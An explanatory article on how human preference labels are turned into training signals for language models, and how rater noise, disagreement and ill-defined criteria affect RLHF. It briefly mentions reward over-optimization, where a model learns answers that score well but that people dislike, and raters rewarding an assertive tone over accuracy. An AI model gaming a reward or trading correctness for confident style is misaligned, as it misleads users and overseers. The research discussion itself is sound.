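# Noisy and Ill-Defined Human Feedback in Language Model Training, and Why Conversation Metrics Must Fit the Application

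## How is human feedback turned into a training signal?

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. After this stage, the model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model at this stage that received the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with state governors, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Developers call this further training post-training, and part of it relies on human feedback, meaning any human judgement of a model's output that developers use to train it.

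Developers use human judgement because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer collects such judgements, trains a second model to predict them, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first applied the technique to simulated robots and Atari games, and began applying it to language models in 2019.

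### What a rater can express

The most common form of feedback is the pairwise choice, in which a rater sees one prompt with two answers and picks one. The prompt, the two answers and a label for the winner form a preference pair. Anthropic's early work offered raters an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. Lambert notes that the developers reduced these ratings to a winner and a loser before training, so slight and strong preferences were recorded identically. Meta tried to keep the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2, but dropped the idea for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. The label "chosen" also means only that the rater preferred an answer to the one alternative shown, and both answers may be wrong.

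A numerical rating, such as a score from one to five, judges an answer on its own. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) warns that reducing a complex answer to one number can be hard and ill-defined, that raters' scores vary a lot, and that ratings don't distinguish well between answers of similar quality. Most developers train on comparisons between answers and use ratings as supporting information.

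A thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply is even easier to collect. It gives one bit of information about one answer, with no alternative for comparison and no reason for the rating.

A written comment gives the rater's reason. In one example from the survey, a rater says that a one-line summary of a passage about AI "misses the ethical concerns." But a comment doesn't include a number that training can raise or lower, so someone has to convert it. Some researchers give the comment back to the model and have it write improved versions of its output.

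Users also give cues unintentionally when they rephrase a question, say thanks or give up. The closest example in the survey is a 2019 project that released a chit-chat model and then trained it to imitate users' replies. Such cues are hard to interpret because users are holding a conversation, not trying to evaluate the model. A "thanks" may just be polite, and a rephrased question may only mean that the user had a second thought.

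### From choices to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training pattern that OpenAI later followed for ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers each. Ranking four answers gives six pairs to compare, and ranking nine gives 36. The team trained a reward model on these pairs, then used it to score the language model's answers to 31,000 further prompts, with no human judging those answers. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

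A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and answer. To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

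Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between two scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 4.2 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

Training adjusts the reward model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For one preference pair it is:

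loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the order reverses.

In the last stage the developer trains the language model itself to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the model at the start of this stage. It is zero when the two are identical. The developer sets β, the weight of the penalty on this movement. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and a language model optimized too strongly for its score starts to give answers that score well but that people do not like.

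### One pair from start to finish

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a white shirt. Answer A gives three short steps. Answer B gives the same steps after two paragraphs on the chemistry of stains. A rater mildly prefers A, and the record becomes "A chosen, B rejected". (The scores and probabilities that follow are illustrative.)

The untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these scores into a σ(−0.3) = 43% chance that a rater picks A, and the loss is −log 0.43, or about 0.85. Training then slightly raises A's score and lowers B's, in proportion to the probability that the model gave the wrong outcome, here 57%, so pairs that it already orders correctly change it less. After many pairs, including others in which raters favoured brevity, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.0. The predicted chance that a rater picks A is now 73%, and the loss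 on this pair has fallen to 0.31.

Now the language model. Pretend that A and B are the only answers it can give, and that it starts out giving A 30% of the time. With β at 0.5, three possible outcomes compare as follows:

| Share of A | Average reward | KL | Reward − 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 76% | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

The best attainable value is the middle one. Lambert derives the general solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Before rescaling, A gets 0.3 × exp(2) = 2.22 and B gets 0.7 × exp(0) = 0.70, so A's new probability is 2.22 / 2.92, or 76%. If the developer lowers β to 0.1, A's probability rises above 99.9%, so a mild preference for a short answer becomes near-certainty even though the raters' feedback hasn't changed.

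A real language model can produce too many answers to list, so in practice it generates a sample of them and the reward model scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights slightly to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is β times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before DPO training. In the example, A scores 0.46 and B scores −0.54, which is again a gap of 1.0.

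### What human preferences are still for in 2026

Much of this work no longer needs a person. For mathematics and code, developers can reward a correct final answer or a passing test. For much of the rest, they use an LLM judge, a language model that receives a question, two answers and some instructions, and returns a verdict. In the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the cost of an AI-written one at less than a cent. Developers also have judges score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. This extends automatic rewards to tasks that have no simple check, such as scientific reasoning.

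Developers still use human preferences where there is no right answer to check. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives the examples of choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, or deciding which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Even reasoning models trained mainly on checkable problems go through large amounts of RLHF. Some studies find that it works best to send the difficult comparisons to people and the bulk to an AI judge. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is the reverse. An AI judge is more consistent, but its errors are systematic, and the model trained on its judgments learns them. Companies treat their human data as a competitive advantage. It may also give them finer control over a model's personality, though Lambert knows of no study that has tested this. Outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI feedback behind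 the latest models.

### Three faults that go by the name of noise

"High-noise" covers several different things. In the wine stain example, if raters choose the short answer 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model turns that into a score gap of 1.0, regardless of why they choose the other answer 27% of the time. There are at least three possible reasons.

Some labelling errors are random. A rater may click the right-hand answer when they meant to click the left, or skim a pair, and would correct the label if shown the pair again. These errors cancel out as more labels are collected. If each label is independently right 73% of the time, a majority of three is right 82% of the time and a majority of five 87%. Other errors follow a pattern. Hurried raters may favour whichever answer is longer or more neatly formatted, and a majority vote among raters who share that bias preserves it. Here,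 label noise means any label that differs from what the rater would choose on careful reflection, so it includes both kinds of error.

Inconsistent feedback is different because it can arise without anyone making a mistake. Different raters, or one rater at different times, judge the same material differently. Someone might find a chatbot's jokey reply charming on a quiet Saturday and irritating on a Monday with a deadline. Or 73% of raters might always want the short answer while 27% always want the chemistry explained. Collecting more labels doesn't resolve this disagreement. It makes the majority preference more certain to win, and the minority preference disappears from the result. Lambert argues that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the interface frames the choice. *Bridging the Gap* formally defines feedback as a function of the prompt and the answers,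 but acknowledges that people may contradict one another about the same outputs and that a single function may not capture this.

The remaining fault lies in the question. A criterion is ill-defined when reasonable raters can interpret it in different ways. For example, if you ask two friends whether a firm or a warm email to your landlord is better, one may be thinking about getting the boiler fixed and the other about staying on good terms. Both are careful, and each would give the same answer again next week, but they might have agreed if you had told them what the email was for.

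In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic say that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, because their purpose was to test the training method. They also asked for the "more helpful and honest" response, so a rater who found one response more helpful and the other more honest had to decide alone which quality mattered more. They collected judgements of helpfulness and harm separately, and the choice of criterion strongly affected what the reward models learned. Models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at predicting judgements of the other, though training on a mixture of both largely fixed this.

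Replacing the human with an LLM judge does not remove the problem. One widely copied judging prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, but includes no instructions for weighing them against each other.

In practice these faults overlap, since a vague instruction leaves more room for mood and taste, but raters' labels can partly separate them. If a rater sees the same pair again and changes the label, the cause is a slip or an unsettled preference. If two raters each stick to their labels but agree once the instruction names a purpose, the original instruction caused the disagreement. If they still differ, they want different things, and someone has to decide whose preference the model should follow. The loss function treats all these cases the same way. Some variants allow for a fixed share of wrong labels, which suits slips better than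 disagreements about what raters want.

### Correcting agreement for chance

All three faults show up first as disagreement between raters. The obvious measure is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same label, and Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% for the contractors who produced their training data. A raw percentage flatters the raters, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

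κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Take two raters who judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose A | 45 | 15 |
| Rater 1 chose B | 12 | 28 |

The raters agree on 45 + 28 = 73 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.73. Rater 1 chose A 60% of the time and Rater 2 chose it 57% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose A on 0.60 × 0.57 = 34.2% of pairs and both would choose B on 0.40 × 0.43 = 17.2%, so chance agreement is 0.514. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514), or about 0.44, which means the raters' agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

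Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. If two moderators each flag a random 5% of messages as toxic, they will agree on about 90% of messages, nearly all of which neither flagged. Their expected kappa is zero.

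## How often do raters disagree, and over what?

Two people comparing the same two chatbot answers typically pick the same winner 60% to 75% of the time. The figure depends heavily on who the raters are, what they compare and how researchers count ties.

### Agreement rates and how researchers count them

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who labelled OpenAI's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. These contractors had passed a screening test, worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. A second group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and labelled none of the training data, agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time.

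For Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, Bai and colleagues reported a different measure, how often Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers. They agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 pairs, with a margin of error of about five points either way. The team had vetted the crowdworkers by the quality of their writing rather than their labels. The dataset left out every pair on which a crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, so guessing at near-ties doesn't fully explain the low figure.

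Raters with more expertise and more time don't obviously agree more. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals in each occupation compared unlabeled work by a model and a human expert, then picked a winner or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two raters' verdicts counted as full agreement if they matched, half if only one was a tie, and none if they picked opposite winners. Agreement averaged 70.8%, compared with the 56% expected if two people chose at random among the three verdicts.

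Agreement in *GDPval* was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project on text summaries, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. The hardest pairs each consisted of two summaries by the same model. Developers often train on pairs like these, so they tend to collect labels where agreement is lowest.

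Allowing ties adds another source of disagreement. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The researchers dropped one person who agreed less with the rest. Among the other five, Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two raters, was a moderate 0.47. In 63% of the disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The summaries project discarded every comparison in which somebody was indifferent, which usually produces a higher agreement figure than counting a tie against a win as a disagreement.

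Agreement rates also depend on how many options raters choose from. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with their hired raters on 46% of summarization tasks, where guessing would have given 25%. Corrected for chance, that is (0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.28. Anthropic's 63% on a two-way choice comes to (0.63 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.26, which is about as good.

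Some questions also divide people more than others. The student raters in *RMB* (2024) agreed 86% of the time on which answer was less harmful and 70% of the time on which was more helpful. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement also varies with the type of request, even when the question stays the same. In *HREF* (2024), four graduates judged each pair of answers, and agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

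### What 73% agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose every pair has one truly better answer, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)²:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 73% implies that p is about 0.84, so roughly one label in six is wrong. Agreement of 63% implies about 0.75, or one wrong label in four.

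For Anthropic's data, the calculation assumes the researchers were no more accurate than the crowdworkers. If the researchers picked the better answer 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would only need to be right 66% of the time to produce the same 63% agreement.

The equation has a second solution, in which raters are right only 16% of the time and still agree with each other 73% of the time. This could happen on pairs where the same feature, such as a confident tone, misleads most raters.

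A more basic problem is the assumption that one answer is better. All three of these situations produce 73% agreement:

- Every pair has a better answer, and each rater finds it 84% of the time.
- Nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 84% of people want one answer and 16% want the other.
- On 46% of pairs everyone agrees, and on the other 54% opinion splits evenly, which gives 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73.

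If the developer collects five labels per pair and takes a majority vote, the vote picks the better answer 97% of the time in the first situation. In the second, it picks the answer most raters prefer, also 97% of the time. In the third, more than half the pairs remain toss-ups however many people vote.

The summaries project offers a partial test. Its raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three raters raised this to 77%. Assuming the researchers' judgements resembled the raters', agreement would rise to about 78% if the disagreements came from mistakes or minority tastes, and wouldn't rise at all if they came from even splits. So even splits can't explain most of the disagreement about those summaries. But the test can't separate mistakes from minority tastes, because both produce the same votes.

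### What the raters differ over

Separating them requires looking at the answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this for two datasets that kept each rater's labels. In MultiPref, 189 people recruited online compared 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters per pair. In HelpSteer2, about 1,000 US crowdworkers scored answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5, with three to five raters for each of 12,000 pairs. The researchers treated the higher-scored answer in each pair as the preferred one.

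A pair counts as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them felt more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it. Agreement between raters, measured by a kappa that gives larger disagreements more weight, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

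The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes: task, response style, refusals and errors. The table gives the share of sampled pairs affected by each cause, leaving out the refusal class. A pair could have several causes.

| Class | Cause | What raters differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Which reading of the request to follow | 20% | 22% |
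| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is more pleasing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | Errors | Whether a mistake is present, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

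The remaining four categories concern refusals. Raters disagreed about refusals on safety grounds, refusals for lack of ability, whether to comply at all, and which of two refusals was better.

One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to imitate a database program: "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One answer introduces the model as a robust, scalable server, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. The user could have wanted either, and the rater can't ask. In MultiPref, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one model answers in 356 words and another in 53.

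Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most disagreements, with factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests playing a part in over 75% of them. This conclusion is a serious problem for the first situation above, in which every disagreement is somebody's mistake. However, the researchers inferred these causes themselves from fairly small samples. When three of them independently labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset, they disagreed to some extent about why the raters had disagreed (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). They may also have overlooked factual errors that one rater caught and another missed, since these are harder to spot than a difference in length.

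Clearer requests would reduce disagreement but probably wouldn't eliminate it. Experts rated 89% of the *GDPval* tasks as well specified, yet raters still agreed only about 71% of the time. They often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness, and a clear request doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

Researchers can also ask raters what they want. For *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank answers to value-laden questions and write criteria for a good answer. One question was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to leave out moral and religious commentary, and others wanted it to explain the relevant Islamic context. Even if everyone reads carefully, no single answer can fully satisfy both groups.

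People also disagree over values on everyday requests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 typical chatbot prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to express different values, such as traditional, secular and balanced. In every country the average preference was close to balanced, but many people clearly leaned one way or the other.

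The same team found that 21 language models, answering in English, leaned almost entirely towards secular and individualist values. When one model gave four answers, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average. Most preference datasets take their answers from models in this way. A religious user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might want a reply that draws on their faith, but if neither answer mentions faith, the label can't record that preference. Agreement rates can therefore understate how much people differ, because raters never see the answers that would divide them most.

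### The material, the rater or the format

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement in language data, sorts the sources of disagreement into the material, the task and the rater. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a COMEDI workshop paper, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tried to separate the three by labelling the same material several times.

They took 720 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and recruited 33 computer science students. Two students judged each pair in two formats at different times. In one format, they rated each answer on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, picked the better one or neither, and marked the size of the difference. The students were asked to judge "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined.

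| | Answers rated separately | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Students had the same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one had none | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

In the first two rows, agreement on the same comparisons is either 59% or 81%, depending on which of two reasonable rules is used to count ties. Developers favour comparisons partly because they expect them to be more reliable than ratings, but in this study the two formats did about equally well.

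The students disagreed over mostly different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. The two sets of ambiguous items overlapped by only 25%, compared with somewhat over 10% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone, and that disagreement depends mostly on the format and the choice of raters.

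The design supports a weaker conclusion, because no student judged the same pair twice in the same format. The data therefore can't separate the effect of a new format from a student's change of mind, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) documents that people often score similar material inconsistently. Still, if the two students disagreed mainly because of fixed differences in taste, they should have disagreed on the same pairs both times.

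To test the effect of the rater, the study also used eight language models as raters. In one test, it counted the answer that was more predictable to a model as that model's preference. The models agreed with each other more than the students did, with kappas of 0.75 or more, but the pairs they disagreed on had less than 7% overlap with the students' ambiguous items. These models had at most 8 billion parameters and were much weaker than the LLM judges available in 2026, so the result may not apply to those judges.

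### One reading or many

When raters interpret "better" differently, a developer can either tell them which interpretation to use or record every interpretation. In a 2022 paper on labelling subjective material, Paul Röttger and colleagues called these approaches prescriptive and descriptive. Prescriptive guidelines set one standard for every rater, so a disagreement means that a rater made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap. Descriptive guidelines ask each rater for their own view, so a disagreement is information about the raters. Röttger and colleagues argue that anyone building a dataset should choose between the two deliberately. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) gives similar advice. It calls disagreement "noise" if better instructions could remove it and "signal" if it comes from raters' beliefs and experience.

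A developer who uses prescriptive guidelines still has to choose the standard. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor who followed both instructions could choose one response from a pair when labelling training data and the other in the final evaluation. Both labels would be correct under their instructions, but neither would reveal the contractor's personal preference.

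Anthropic's data fits neither approach well. The crowdworkers applied their own ideas of helpfulness, as they would under descriptive guidelines, but training pooled their labels into one score as if they had shared a definition. *CoVal* has two versions. The full dataset contains all usable criteria participants wrote, including contradictory ones. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per question, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that recruiting diverse raters isn't enough if training then reduces several acceptable answers to one target.

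Developers can also raise agreement by discarding labels after collecting them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for over 40,000 comparisons by specialist raters, far above any other agreement figure in this section. They collected three to five labels for each pair on a six-point scale, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. They attribute the high agreement to careful recruitment and quality control as well as this filtering.

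Filtering of this kind would produce high agreement even from poor raters. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three always match, so keeping the three most similar labels gives perfect agreement. Filtering also raises agreement on a six-point scale, but by less. In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 for the initial labels to 0.706 after the team kept the three closest labels and ran further quality checks. Dsouza and Kovatchev raised the kappa of their comparisons from 0.43 to 0.72 just by removing the 13% that were ambiguous.

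Discarding those labels improves the data if they were mistakes, but it removes evidence of real disagreement if they came from people who wanted a different answer. A kappa of 0.89 could result from either case, so a published agreement rate is hard to interpret without the rate before filtering.

### Length, formatting and an assertive tone

The style disagreements in *Diverging Preferences* are mostly legitimate differences in taste, such as whether an answer should be thorough or short. But hurried raters may mistake length, tidy headings or a confident tone for signs of good content.

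Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for this effect in crowdworkers' judgements. One group checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusals. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of material in the request lowered it much less.

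In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively, then collected judgements of 1,500 texts. They also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more of them when the tone was assertive. In cautious texts, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary texts, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

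Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. This could be partly because good answers sound more assured. The error counts are stronger evidence, because the researchers had changed the tone themselves, though they acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased. Anthropic's crowdworkers behaved similarly. Bai and colleagues report that the workers had been told "lying isn't helpful", but often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have checked with a click.

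Raters who share a bias like this will agree with each other, which makes the bias harder to notice than a difference in taste.

Instructions may reduce the influence of style on ratings. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the developers told raters to focus on the substance of an answer and to write down reasons for each choice. Stylistic factors came up in 5.9% of those reasons, which the developers take as a sign that the instructions worked. That figure excludes length, which was a separate category. Written reasons are also weak evidence, because a rater who trusts an answer for its confident tone will probably write that it was accurate.

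The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends fact-checking and expert labels against confident errors, and evaluations that control for length against verbosity. LMArena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, uses a control of the second kind to rank models. Its "style control" adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ × (style of A − style of B))

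Here r is the score of the model that wrote the answer. Style stands for measurable features such as length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, each with its own weight in practice. The weight γ is the value that best fits the votes. Suppose γ is 0.3 for length and two models have equal scores, but A's answer is one unit longer. The formula predicts that voters will choose A 57% of the time, and it attributes the extra 7 percentage points to length instead of raising A's score.

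This correction treats every effect of length alike. An answer might be longer because it is padded, or because it includes a useful warning that the shorter one left out. If voters reward both, γ absorbs both effects, and the model that gave the warning loses credit for it. To tell the two apart, someone would have to read the answers with a particular user's needs in mind.

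## Does a single rater have a stable preference to report?

Developers who train on preference pairs assume that each rater has a preference and that the label records it, apart from occasional mistakes. But if the same rater would choose differently next week, some of the disagreement between raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency. Survey researchers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply that work to human feedback in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

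### Answering without an opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the earlier answers barely predicted the later ones, which suggested that many people had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option to a survey changes the results greatly. The "tie" button in some preference tasks records a judgement that the two answers are equally good, so it can't substitute for "I don't know".

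The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme problem in 1995. People often have relevant values but no ready-made ranking of the options, so they construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently after reading about a 90% survival rate than after reading about a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

A constructed preference still carries some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater would choose answer A in 75% of the contexts in which you might ask, a developer can reasonably train on this as a weak preference for A. They object to training on a choice that depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as which answer came first, or on a choice from a rater who never had a preference.

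When a criterion such as "helpful" is ill-defined, raters may each have a firm preference but judge different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Ghafouri and colleagues call these different constructs that share a label.

Asking again reveals only some of these problems:

| What is behind the answer | Same question again | Same question, reworded |
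|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Answer varies | Answer varies |
| A preference constructed on the spot | Answer may vary | Answer may follow the wording |
| A settled preference about another quality | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |
| A settled preference about the intended quality | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |

The last two rows are identical, so a developer who wants to know what raters mean by "helpful" has to interview them or compare patterns of answers across groups. Repetition also misses stable biases, because a rater who is always swayed by a confident tone will answer consistently.

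### One greeting, three scores

In most preference datasets, no rater sees the same material twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets with material close enough to repeated to test whether a rater's preferences are stable. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), people chatted with language models and rated the answers by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful requests to a chatbot were.

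The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences in each dataset. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs, and the typical PluriHarms rater on 37%.

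The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. In a robustness check on a much wider set of about 44,000 pairs, 55% were inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. The researchers also matched items by how similar their prompts were. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers, and a careful rater might well give two different answers different scores.

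For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. This left 44 cases, with scores 15 to 90 points apart and an average gap of 35. They sorted these cases into four classes:

| Class | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 10, 50, 100 |
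| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply that agrees with a political statement | 63, 85 |

A measurement artifact is a score that suggests the rater misunderstood the task or didn't read the answer. Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for an ordinary greeting belong in this class because nobody could have a real preference that matches all three. The reply about Kanye, by contrast, could look balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side of it each time.

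These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings, because they describe 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected for being inconsistent. The researchers also sorted the cases by judgement. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently, and that an absent preference and a very unstable one can produce the same scores. Because they used the type of content to decide the class, some association between the two was inevitable. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, went into the non-attitude class, and the researchers cite this strong association as evidence that their classes are meaningful.

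Some of the 44 cases may also be two copies of one reply that the rater scored side by side, not at different times. After the opening turn in PRISM, each participant continued with a preferred model, which generated two similar replies to each message. For a message as simple as "thank you", the two replies could easily be identical. Giving them different scores would still be odd, but it wouldn't show that the rater's opinion had changed over time.

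### The same request in different words

No rater in PluriHarms saw the same request twice, so the researchers compared each rater's scores on similar requests with different wording. They found seven such pairs and judged that three of them asked for the same thing. On those three, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

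Two of these pairs show why it matters how the inconsistency is distributed:

| Pair | Scores more than 30 points apart | Average for first wording | Average for second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 22% | 48 | 49 |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 80 | 65 |

Individual raters were about equally erratic on both pairs. On the app requests, their shifts cancelled out, so the average barely moved. On the reactor requests, the shifts mostly went the same way, so adding raters would not remove the effect of the wording.

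However, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The second reactor request is about how to "maximize reactor power output", which some raters could have read as an engineering problem. If so, those raters had a stable view of harm but understood the two requests differently.

For the other four pairs, the researchers judged one request worse, for example because it targeted younger children or asked for more graphic cruelty. Raters scored the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher only 8% of the time. So most raters weren't answering at random, even when the requests differed only slightly.

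### Removing the inconsistent raters

The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different definition of inconsistency, which doesn't involve repeated or reworded questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues used language models to sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, they calculated:

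inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same rater's scores

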